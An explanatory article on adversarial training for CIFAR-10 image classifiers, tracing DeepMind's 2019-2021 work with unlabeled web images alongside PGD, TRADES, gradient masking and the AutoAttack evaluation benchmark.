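# Adversarial training with unlabeled and generated data at DeepMind, 2019 to 2021

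## Adversarial training and how robust accuracy is measured

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm slightly changes each image to increase the model's error as much as possible, and the model learns to classify the changed image correctly. The attack runs again at every training step, because a change that fooled the model earlier may no longer fool it.

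Between 2019 and 2021, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, tested how robust adversarial training alone could make image classifiers, given more data, larger networks and better training recipes. The group added unlabeled images from the web, then data augmentation, then images sampled from generative models. The best accuracy under attack on the field's standard benchmark rose from about 53% to 66%. An ordinary network classifies about 96% of the same images correctly when it is not under attack. But accuracy under attack means little unless the reader knows which attack was used, and much of the early work in the field went wrong on this point.

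### Small changes that add up

The benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as deer, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives each image as 3,072 numbers.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the usual threat model for CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this as an ℓ∞ bound with ε = 8/255, because they rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest entry. The attacker usually also knows the network's weights. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test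 images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within the threat model.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can do so much. Suppose it computes a score w·x + b, with one weight for each of the 3,072 values, and answers "deer" when the score is positive. To lower the score of a deer, the attacker goes through the weights one by one. Where a weight is positive, the attacker lowers that pixel value by ε, and where it is negative, the attacker raises the value by ε. Every change pushes the same way, and the score falls by

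ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|)

Suppose every weight has size 0.02. A single pixel value can then move the score by 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006. All 3,072 together can move it by 1.93, enough for the model to misclassify a deer image that scored 1.5. Random noise of the same size would be harmless because the effects of individual pixel values would mostly cancel. It would typically move the score by about 0.035, some 55 times less.

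Close to a given image, a neural network often behaves as if it were linear, with the gradient of the loss in the role of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, as the attacker above did. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to zero.

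### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defender's task into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the attacker's change, L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse, and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the loss is small for every allowed change, no attack within the threat model can succeed, whatever its design. This set the formula apart from earlier defences, which people had built against particular attacks.

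Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard and infeasible in practice for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from a random change δ within the allowed limits.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. This is ordinary backpropagation, carried through to the input.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
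4. If a value has gone past its limit, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, for K steps in all.

In symbols, one step is

δ ← proj( δ + α · sign(∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

For example, an attacker might be allowed to move a pixel value of 100 anywhere between 92 and 108. If the attack starts at 103 and takes steps of 2, and the gradient keeps its sign, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 108, where it stays.

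The rest of the training step is conventional. The network receives x + δ in place of x, and its weights are updated to reduce the loss there. By Danskin's theorem, this update also reduces the inner maximum for smooth functions. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss under attack fall steadily during training. Each attack step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten attack steps takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training.

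The evidence that PGD finds changes that are nearly the worst came from experiments. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different points, but the loss there was almost always about the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This held up fairly well on their own network, but it failed badly on other people's networks. On their own network, they measured a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and the best attacks of the next three years lowered the public version's robust accuracy to about 44%.

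Mądry and colleagues tried training against the one-step attack, which takes less computation. At this ε, the network fitted the narrow set of changes that the attack produces and had no robustness to PGD.

### TRADES and the price of robustness

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) begins by writing robust error as the sum of a natural error and a boundary error. The natural error comes from images the model misclassifies even without an attack. The boundary error comes from images it classifies correctly but that lie so near a decision boundary that an allowed change carries them across.

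Reducing either natural error or robust error can increase the other, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a toy example. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε and labelled them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point has a neighbour of the opposite class within ε. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer. Images of deer and trucks do not alternate like this at a distance of 8/255, since people can still tell them apart, so the example proves only that the two aims can conflict. Experiments are needed to measure how much they conflict on real photographs.

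Their training loss, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to penalise any difference between the predictions for the attacked and original images. The number β sets the weight of the second term. On a small network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Most of the gain in robust accuracy was already present at β = 1, where robust accuracy was 44.7% and clean accuracy was 87.0%. With a larger network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy under the same attack, almost ten points above the figure they gave for Mądry and colleagues'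 network.

The second term compares the model's prediction on an image with its prediction on a nearby input. It requires no label, so one can compute it for any image, which became important soon afterwards.

### Why generalisation became the problem

By 2019, adversarial training could make a network robust on its training images, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new images. The DeepMind paper *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the Mądry network had a robust accuracy of nearly 100% on its training images and 46% on test images. An ordinary network also fits its training set almost perfectly, but it gets 96% of new images right. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 4 points without an attacker and more than 50 with one.

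This narrowed down the possible explanations. The network resisted attack on almost all of the 50,000 training images, so evidently it was large enough to represent a robust classifier for those images and the optimiser found one. The failure was in transferring that robustness to new images. With 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy, Zhang and colleagues' decomposition splits the 54 points of robust error into 13 points of natural error and 41 of boundary error. Most of the robust error therefore came from test images that the network classified correctly until they were perturbed.

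Two findings strengthened the case for training on more images. The first was a theoretical argument that robustness needs far more data than ordinary accuracy does. The second was the observation, in 2020, that robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through training while it still rises on training images. To tell whether more images helped, researchers first needed a reliable way to measure robust accuracy.

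### Every attack gives an upper bound

A robust accuracy of 46% means that one particular attack failed on 46% of the test images. Those images may still have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured one but can never be higher. Using more test images does not reduce this bias. Ordinary testing does not have it, because a random sample of test images is as likely to give an accuracy that is too high as one that is too low.

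Proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy to complement the upper bound from attacks. For one network trained on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, a verification method guarantees at least 93.32% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, and the strongest attack of 2020 reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value is between the two. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, no verification method of the time could guarantee robust accuracy close to what adversarial training appeared to achieve, so attacks were the only practical way to measure it.

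Attacks most often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, a defect that makes gradient attacks fail without making the model robust. One form comes from numerical rounding. The usual attack loss is the cross-entropy, and its gradient shrinks as the model's confidence in the right class approaches 100%. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but it pushes the confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in this state. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but fell to 40.22% under a set of better attacks. Dividing its outputs by a constant restored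 most of the gradient.

Training against a weak attack can also produce masking. The network's training loss can fall because the loss surface becomes so jagged around each image that a few gradient steps fail to find an effective attack. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained the same network with different numbers of PGD steps, then tested each version against a strong attack. With one or two training steps, clean accuracy was about 84% and robust accuracy was 0.0%. Robust accuracy was 45.9% with four steps and 46.1% with sixteen. Robustness rose abruptly between two and four steps, and clean accuracy did not indicate which models were robust.

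### DeepMind's warning and the group behind it

The group had studied the problem from the attacker's side a year earlier in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018). The paper distinguished a model's true adversarial risk from the risk that a given attack reveals, and called the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Estimating obscurity required an attack that did not rely on gradients, so they used SPSA, a method from the 1990s. SPSA randomly nudges all pixel values up or down at once, measures the loss, repeats the measurement with every nudge reversed, and uses the difference between the two losses to estimate the slope. Averaging these estimates over many random patterns gives a usable direction even where the true gradient is zero or undefined.

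Much of the reported robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to clean up images before classifying them, fell from 75% to about 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A defence that resized and padded images at random fell from 36% to 1% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The winner of a 2017 defence competition, which removed adversarial changes with a denoising network, fell from 75% to 0%. Plain PGD through the denoiser and classifier together was enough to break it, without SPSA. The original evaluation had attacked only the undefended classifier and then tested the defended one on the resulting images.

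Adversarial training was the exception. The adversarially trained network kept 51% accuracy against SPSA, more than the 47% it kept against PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues called this far from conclusive, which is fair, because SPSA is an inefficient attack and its failure to break a defence proves little. Still, the result was a good reason to spend the next three years on adversarial training rather than on the many cleverer defences then available. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines by researchers from several institutions, takes a similar view of the field, stating that others soon showed most published defences to be wrong.

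In the 2018 paper, Uesato and colleagues also gave a safety reason for studying small images. They argued that in some uses a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable, and that good average performance is little evidence about the worst case. It is impossible to search all possible inputs for the worst one, but it is feasible to search a small region around a known image, where the right answer is also known. They regarded this as a simpler setting for studying worst-case guarantees and a necessary part of the full problem, and they thanked Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, for early discussions. In March 2019 Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal described the wider programme in a DeepMind blog post, *Towards Robust and Verified AI*. The programme covered testing whether a model meets a specification, training it to meet one,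 and proving that it does. The CIFAR-10 work is part of the training strand but relies heavily on testing. Gowal led much of it from 2019 on, with Chongli Qin and Timothy Mann among the regular co-authors, and Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi joined for the 2021 papers.

### One target at a time

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's own attack for testing models, called MultiTargeted. Ordinary PGD aims for any wrong class, so it moves towards whichever one currently scores highest, even if that class can't overtake the correct one within the allowed perturbation. For example, suppose an attacker can move an image of class 0 left or right by up to ε. Moving right raises the score of class 1, but never enough to overtake class 0. Moving left raises the score of class 2, which overtakes class 0 just before the limit.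 If PGD starts on the right, it moves towards class 1 and stops at the limit without finding a misclassification. With two random starts, it succeeds three times in four.

MultiTargeted avoids relying on luck by running PGD once for each wrong class t, each time maximising only the difference between the score of t and the score of the true class. It counts the image as broken if any run succeeds, which takes nine runs on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues proved that if the network is exactly linear within the allowed region, these runs always find an adversarial example where one exists. Adversarially trained networks are nearly linear around CIFAR-10 images, and on them a single MultiTargeted restart lowered accuracy more than hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD. On a much less linear MNIST network, ordinary PGD with many restarts was slightly better. A tester who does not know which kind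 of network they have should run both attacks.

If near-linearity makes a model easy to test honestly, one could train for it directly. That was the idea of Qin and colleagues' local linearization. They measured how far the loss departs from a straight line around an image:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |

The first two terms are the true change in the loss, and the last is the change that the gradient predicts. The loss under attack can exceed the clean loss by no more than the predicted change plus γ, so Qin and colleagues trained networks to keep both the predicted change and γ small. Finding the worst departure from linearity also requires an inner search, but a much shorter one. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, two steps were enough, compared with the 30 used in standard adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. Robust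 accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for standard adversarial training, but this was measured only under an ordinary PGD attack because MultiTargeted was too slow with 1,000 classes.

On CIFAR-10, their best network reached 52.81% robust accuracy under MultiTargeted, about level with the 52.58% they measured for the published TRADES model. The later gains start from this baseline of about 53%. The method also reduced gradient masking, as intended. Moving from a weaker to a stronger attack lowered the accuracy of one of their networks by 2.2 points, compared with 5.6 points for a similar adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, the method brought no improvement. Its robust accuracy was near 6%, like that of its competitors, and its clean accuracy was much lower. The later DeepMind studies returned to standard adversarial training and TRADES.

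### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Even a good attack needs tuning, and researchers have little incentive to tune an attack on their own defence. Croce and Hein tried to remove the need for tuning. They attributed PGD's failures to the cross-entropy loss and the fixed step size, and replaced both. Their attack, Auto-PGD, starts with steps as large as 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. To replace cross-entropy, they proposed a loss built from a ratio of differences between the network's outputs. Multiplying all outputs by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the arithmetic trick described above no longer works.

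AutoAttack, the test they assembled, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Variety among the attacks matters more than the strength of any one of them. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested, the cross-entropy attack fell short of the best attack on the same model by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70, and the second attack in the list by at most 12. Later work supports the conclusion that no single loss is reliable. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that switching between losses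 during one run lowered measured robust accuracy by about another point on average.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. The results for two DeepMind models barely changed. Qin and colleagues' model was the one exception, with a robust accuracy 0.03 points above the reported 52.81%, and the figure in Uesato and colleagues' paper on unlabeled data fell from 56.30% to 56.03%. DeepMind had already evaluated both models with MultiTargeted, which took much more computation than AutoAttack.

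Researchers have run more of these attacks on the public TRADES network than on most others, all at ε = 0.031, which is just under 8/255. The TRADES network's clean accuracy is 84.92%.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack | 81.58% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepFool, an early minimal-change attack | 61.38% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% | Zhang and colleagues |
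| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Tuned PGD, 50 steps, 20 restarts | 54.05% | Gowal and colleagues |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 53.70% | Gowal and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | Croce and Hein |
| MultiTargeted | 53.07% | Gowal and colleagues |

Running the same attack for fifty times as many steps lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.2 points. Better tuning, with new starting points, lowered it by more than two points. Two attacks from different laboratories, with different losses and optimisers, gave robust accuracies that differed by 0.01 points. This agreement is the best reason to think that the remaining 53% mostly reflects real robustness, though it does not prove it.

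In 2020 Croce, Hein and several colleagues built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, around AutoAttack. It admits only classifiers that have useful gradients with respect to the input, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because AutoAttack is unreliable on defences that break these conditions. Random resizing would fail the second condition, and PixelDefend the third. The leaderboard also marks models that used extra training data. AutoAttack supplies the standard score, but *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which describes a leaderboard of more than 120 models, notes that each entry also lists the best known accuracy, so a stronger attack can still lower a model's standing. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

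### A ten-point difference

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, combined the two approaches by attacking each model with both versions of Auto-PGD and then with MultiTargeted. They trained a very large network on extra unlabeled images using MART, a training loss from 2020 that treats misclassified images differently from the rest. The network's robust accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger set of attacks. Judged by 20-step PGD alone, it would have set a record, more than five points above the 65.88% that the group eventually reported for its best model.

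Weak tests can also rank models in the wrong order, which can lead researchers to choose a worse training method. The same study compared six combinations of training loss and attack loss for networks trained only on CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training with an attack on the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class ranked first under 40-step PGD, with 54.7% robust accuracy. Under the full suite of attacks, it ranked fifth, with 48.8%.

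When the DeepMind group trained its baseline network ten times, robust accuracy was 50.80% with a spread of 0.23 points. On two models from other laboratories, its suite of attacks agreed with the published AutoAttack scores to within 0.06 points. A gain of a full point under these tests is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points from a single training run could easily be.

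## Unlabeled images in place of labeled ones

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust classification can need far more training data than ordinary classification, even when the data are very simple. They studied two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. Each sample gets a label y of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then

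x = y·θ* + σ·z

Here θ* is an unknown vector with d entries and a length of √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The vector z is Gaussian noise, and σ, the size of the noise in each entry, is of the order of d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in any single entry is much larger than the signal, so a classifier must combine weak evidence from many entries to succeed.

One labeled sample is enough for ordinary accuracy. If the learner sets w = y·x and classifies new points by the sign of w·x, its error is at most 1% with high probability. Robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of size ε takes many more samples. If w is instead the average of n labeled samples, each multiplied by its label, the robust error is at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing.

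The gap arises because the attacker can exploit noise in the classifier's weights. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.25, and every entry of θ* is +1 or −1. A classifier built from one labeled sample has the right weights plus noise of size 5 in each. Its score for a new point of the positive class averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it almost never falls below zero. As with the linear deer classifier above, the attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700, nearly all of it due to noise, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and roughly half of the points are misclassified. Averaging ten labeled samples cuts the noise in each weight to about 1.6. The average score is still 10,000, but the attack lowers it by only about 3,800, so almost every point is still classified correctly.

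Noise in the weights does little harm to the ordinary score because it mostly cancels, but the attacker can exploit every noisy weight. To prevent this, the learner must reduce the noise per weight to about 1/ε. That takes about ε²σ² samples, which is on the order of ε²√d because σ² is on the order of √d.

The lower bound holds for any learner because, after a few samples, even the best possible estimate of θ* is small in every entry. If no entry of the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker may subtract the whole estimate from positive points and add it to negative ones. The learner then cannot tell the two classes apart from the samples it has seen, however much computation it uses.

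Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and Schmidt and colleagues also found a distribution without this gap. In their second model, every entry is +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single sample is enough for robust accuracy too. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The most direct evidence of the gap in photographs came from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a collection of more than 600,000 images of digits, on which ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

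### One label is enough in theory

Uesato and colleagues asked whether the extra samples need labels. People have to label images by hand, while a program can collect unlabeled images from the web at little cost. In the same Gaussian model, with somewhat less noise, they proved that one labeled sample and a constant times ε²√d unlabeled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

1. Build a first classifier from the single labeled sample.
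2. Use it to assign a label to every unlabeled sample.
3. Multiply each unlabeled sample by its assigned label, and take the average as the final classifier.

Researchers call labels of this kind pseudo-labels. The first classifier isn't robust, but nobody attacks the unlabeled samples, so it labels them correctly at least 99% of the time. A correct pseudo-label adds θ* to the average and a wrong one subtracts it, so the average still contains at least 0.98·θ*. The noise shrinks as more samples come in, much as it would with true labels. Each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own sample, so the errors are not independent of the noise. Uesato and colleagues handled this by bounding the worst case. The number of samples needed is of the same order as with full supervision, so in this model all of the extra data can be unlabeled.

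Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), a group mainly at Stanford, proved nearly the same theorem at the same time in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their proof allows for a much less accurate first classifier, with only about 58% of the pseudo-labels needing to be right. They also showed that if only a fraction α of the unlabeled samples belongs to either class and the rest is noise, the total number required grows by a factor of 1/α². With half of the samples irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many.

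### Unsupervised adversarial training

To carry the idea over to neural networks, Uesato and colleagues split the adversarial risk into two parts:

adversarial risk ≤ P[ f(x) ≠ y ] + P[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for some allowed δ ]

They called the first part the classification loss and the second the smoothness loss. The split resembles Zhang and colleagues' natural and boundary errors, and in both cases the second part contains no label. The smoothness loss is also by far the larger part, as the figures for the Mądry network showed. Unsupervised adversarial training (UAT) therefore uses unlabeled images to reduce the smoothness loss. Its three versions differ in what the network should predict for an attacked image without a label.

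UAT-OT, with "online targets", uses the network's own current prediction for the unattacked image:

L_OT = E [ max over δ of KL( p_θ̂(·|x), p_θ(·|x + δ) ) ]

Here p_θ(·|x) stands for the probabilities the network assigns to the classes. θ̂ marks a frozen copy of the weights, so that training moves the prediction for the attacked image towards the prediction for the clean image and never the reverse. Without the frozen copy, the network learned to give every class the same probability on unlabeled images. No attack can change such a prediction, so the training loss was low, but test accuracy was close to chance.

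UAT-FT, with "fixed targets", follows the procedure of the theorem. An ordinary network learns from the labeled images and assigns a pseudo-label ŷ(x) to each unlabeled one. A new network then goes through standard adversarial training on those labels, where CE is the cross-entropy loss:

L_FT = E [ max over δ of CE( ŷ(x), p_θ(·|x + δ) ) ]

UAT++ combines the two losses. It minimises the adversarial cross-entropy on labeled and pseudo-labeled images together, plus λ·L_OT with λ = 5. It finds each attacked image with ten steps of PGD and uses the same attacked image in both terms to save computation.

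### Results with most labels removed

Uesato and colleagues first tested this by hiding labels they already had. On CIFAR-10 they kept 4,000 labels, used up to 32,000 other training images without labels, and set 10,000 images aside for validation. On SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and used up to 60,000 unlabeled images, with a smaller ε of 0.01. The attack was 20 steps of the fast gradient sign method, which is close to plain PGD and fairly weak.

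| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| The few labeled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus unlabeled images (UAT++) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all labeled | 55.5% | 86.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, UAT++ achieved over 95% of the improvement that labels would have brought. The accuracies reported in the paper give somewhat lower figures, with UAT++ gaining 21.6 of a possible 23.0 points on CIFAR-10 (94%) and 18.4 of 20.2 points on SVHN (91%). The main text gives 97.6% and 97.9%, which are close to the ratios of the final accuracies, 54.1 to 55.5 and 84.4 to 86.2. Such a ratio is a poor measure of improvement, because a method that gained nothing on SVHN would still score 77%. On both datasets, the final accuracy of UAT++ was less than two points below the accuracy reached with labels.

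Robust accuracy fell faster when labels became scarcer. With 2,000 labels on CIFAR-10 it was 51.9%, and with 1,000 it was 47.7%.

Online targets alone raised robust accuracy over training on only the labeled images by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN. Fixed targets did clearly better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabeled images, and about equally well on SVHN. Combining the two worked best on both datasets. The strength of the training attack also mattered. Virtual adversarial training, an earlier method for learning from unlabeled images, resembles UAT-OT but takes a single attack step, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.4 points lower.

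### Training on wrong labels

The theorem holds even when some pseudo-labels are wrong, and Uesato and colleagues tested how many wrong ones a real network can tolerate. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half. They used the first half only to train the classifiers that assign pseudo-labels. These classifiers were trained on 500 to 20,000 images and had error rates from 48% down to 7%. In the second half, 4,000 images kept their true labels and 16,000 received pseudo-labels. For comparison, they also replaced true labels at random with wrong ones.

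Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. With 48% wrong, it was still 6.3 points above the best method that used only the labeled images. When the errors were random, the margin was 8.0 points at the highest noise level, where about half the labels were wrong. Ordinary training on the same pseudo-labels was much more sensitive to errors, with clean accuracy falling by about 0.78 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels.

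Uesato and colleagues concluded that the unlabeled images mainly improve smoothness. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the pseudo-label "dog". Adversarial training teaches the network to classify every allowed variation of that photograph as a dog. The classification is wrong, but the network still learns to keep its answer constant around a natural photograph, and the 4,000 true labels help to correct the classification. This explanation fits the results and the success of UAT-OT, which uses no pseudo-labels. But the experiment measured only final accuracies, so it doesn't show directly which part of the loss improved on test images.

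### Images from the web

Benchmark images with hidden labels are an easy case because people have already selected them. As a more realistic source, Uesato and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2008 collection of about 79 million colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its makers searched for some 75,000 words on image search engines and stored the results without checking them. CIFAR-10 is a small subset of this collection, selected and labeled by hand.

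Most of the collection falls outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the group filtered it automatically. They kept images whose search words named a CIFAR-10 class or one of its subtypes and removed near-duplicates of test images. About 2 million images remained, including a million for "dog" but only 50,000 for "deer" or "frog". The group then ranked the images in each class by the confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which had 96.0% clean accuracy, and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class. If a class had too few images above 50% confidence, they repeated some.

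Removing near-duplicates of test images lowered robust accuracies by roughly 0.5 to 2 points compared with a first version of the paper, in which the group had removed only exact copies. The web images still depended partly on human labels, because the filter used search words and a classifier trained on the labeled training set.

All the networks below also used the full labeled CIFAR-10 training set. The network without web images is the published TRADES model, which is slightly wider than the others.

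| Web images | Network depth | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 86.75% | 62.89% | 55.04% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

The best network reached 56.30% under MultiTargeted, 3.7 points above TRADES and a record at the time. At a depth of 34 layers, adding 200,000 web images raised accuracy by 5.1 points under the weak attack but only 0.8 under MultiTargeted. The other 2.9 points came from making the network three times as deep. Uesato and colleagues turned to deeper networks because, with so much data, the smaller network no longer fitted even its training images under attack. With CIFAR-10 alone, the problem had been overfitting. The larger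 dataset plausibly made the extra depth useful, but the paper reports no 106-layer network trained without web images, so its results can't separate the two effects. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) discusses the Gaussian result alongside later theorems on network size and concludes that robust models need both a lot of data and a lot of parameters.

With 500,000 web images, robust accuracy fell to 48.99%, lower than with no web images. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to the larger share of images that did not belong to the ten classes. The source of the images also mattered in an experiment with 4,000 labels. Replacing 32,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images with web images lowered robust accuracy under the weak attack from 54.1% to 48.6%, which was still about 16 points better than using no unlabeled images.

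Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, who made the collection, withdrew it in 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that it contained offensive images and used racist and sexist slurs as category names. The three makers judged the images too many and too small to check by hand, and asked researchers to delete their copies. Researchers therefore cannot properly repeat the selection from the original source, though DeepMind and the Stanford group had already published their filtered subsets.

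### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues used the same collection and gained more robustness from it. In their method, robust self-training, an ordinary network assigns the pseudo-labels, and a second network learns from labeled and pseudo-labeled images with the TRADES loss. The main difference from UAT++ is that robust self-training applies the cross-entropy term to the unmodified image rather than the attacked one. Both methods also penalize changes in prediction under attack.

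Carmon and colleagues also filtered the images differently. They ignored the search words and trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for "none of these", using a million random web images as examples of the eleventh. From about 66 million candidates, they kept the 50,000 images for each CIFAR-10 class that the classifier was most confident about. Many of the images selected as frogs and deer showed something else, but they estimated that 90 to 95% of the 500,000 images were relevant.

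Stanford's WRN-28-10, a much shallower network than DeepMind's best, reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under the Stanford group's own tuned PGD attack. Under the 20-step attack that both groups used, the two networks had similar robust accuracy, with 63.1% for Stanford's and 63.65% for DeepMind's. Croce and Hein later ran the stronger AutoAttack on both, and Stanford's network scored higher, with 59.5% to DeepMind's 56.0%.

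The same images barely improved ordinary accuracy. When Carmon and colleagues used them for self-training without attacks, clean accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.4%, and the network had no robustness. With adversarial training, the 500,000 images raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, from 54.1% in their best run of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 alone. Some training settings differed between those two runs, but they are unlikely to explain a gain about twenty times larger than the gain in clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry from their Gaussian clouds.

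Carmon and colleagues measured the value of labels on SVHN with an ε of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labeled images. It rose to 86.0% when they added 531,000 images with pseudo-labels, and to 86.4% when all of the added images had true labels instead. The pseudo-labels captured about 96% of the improvement that true labels gave, but conditions were favourable because the added images were easier than the test images and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

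Carmon and colleagues also reported a gain that does not depend on any attack, so a weak attack cannot explain it. They used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees, up to a small statistical error, that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. At ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, unlabeled images raised the guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

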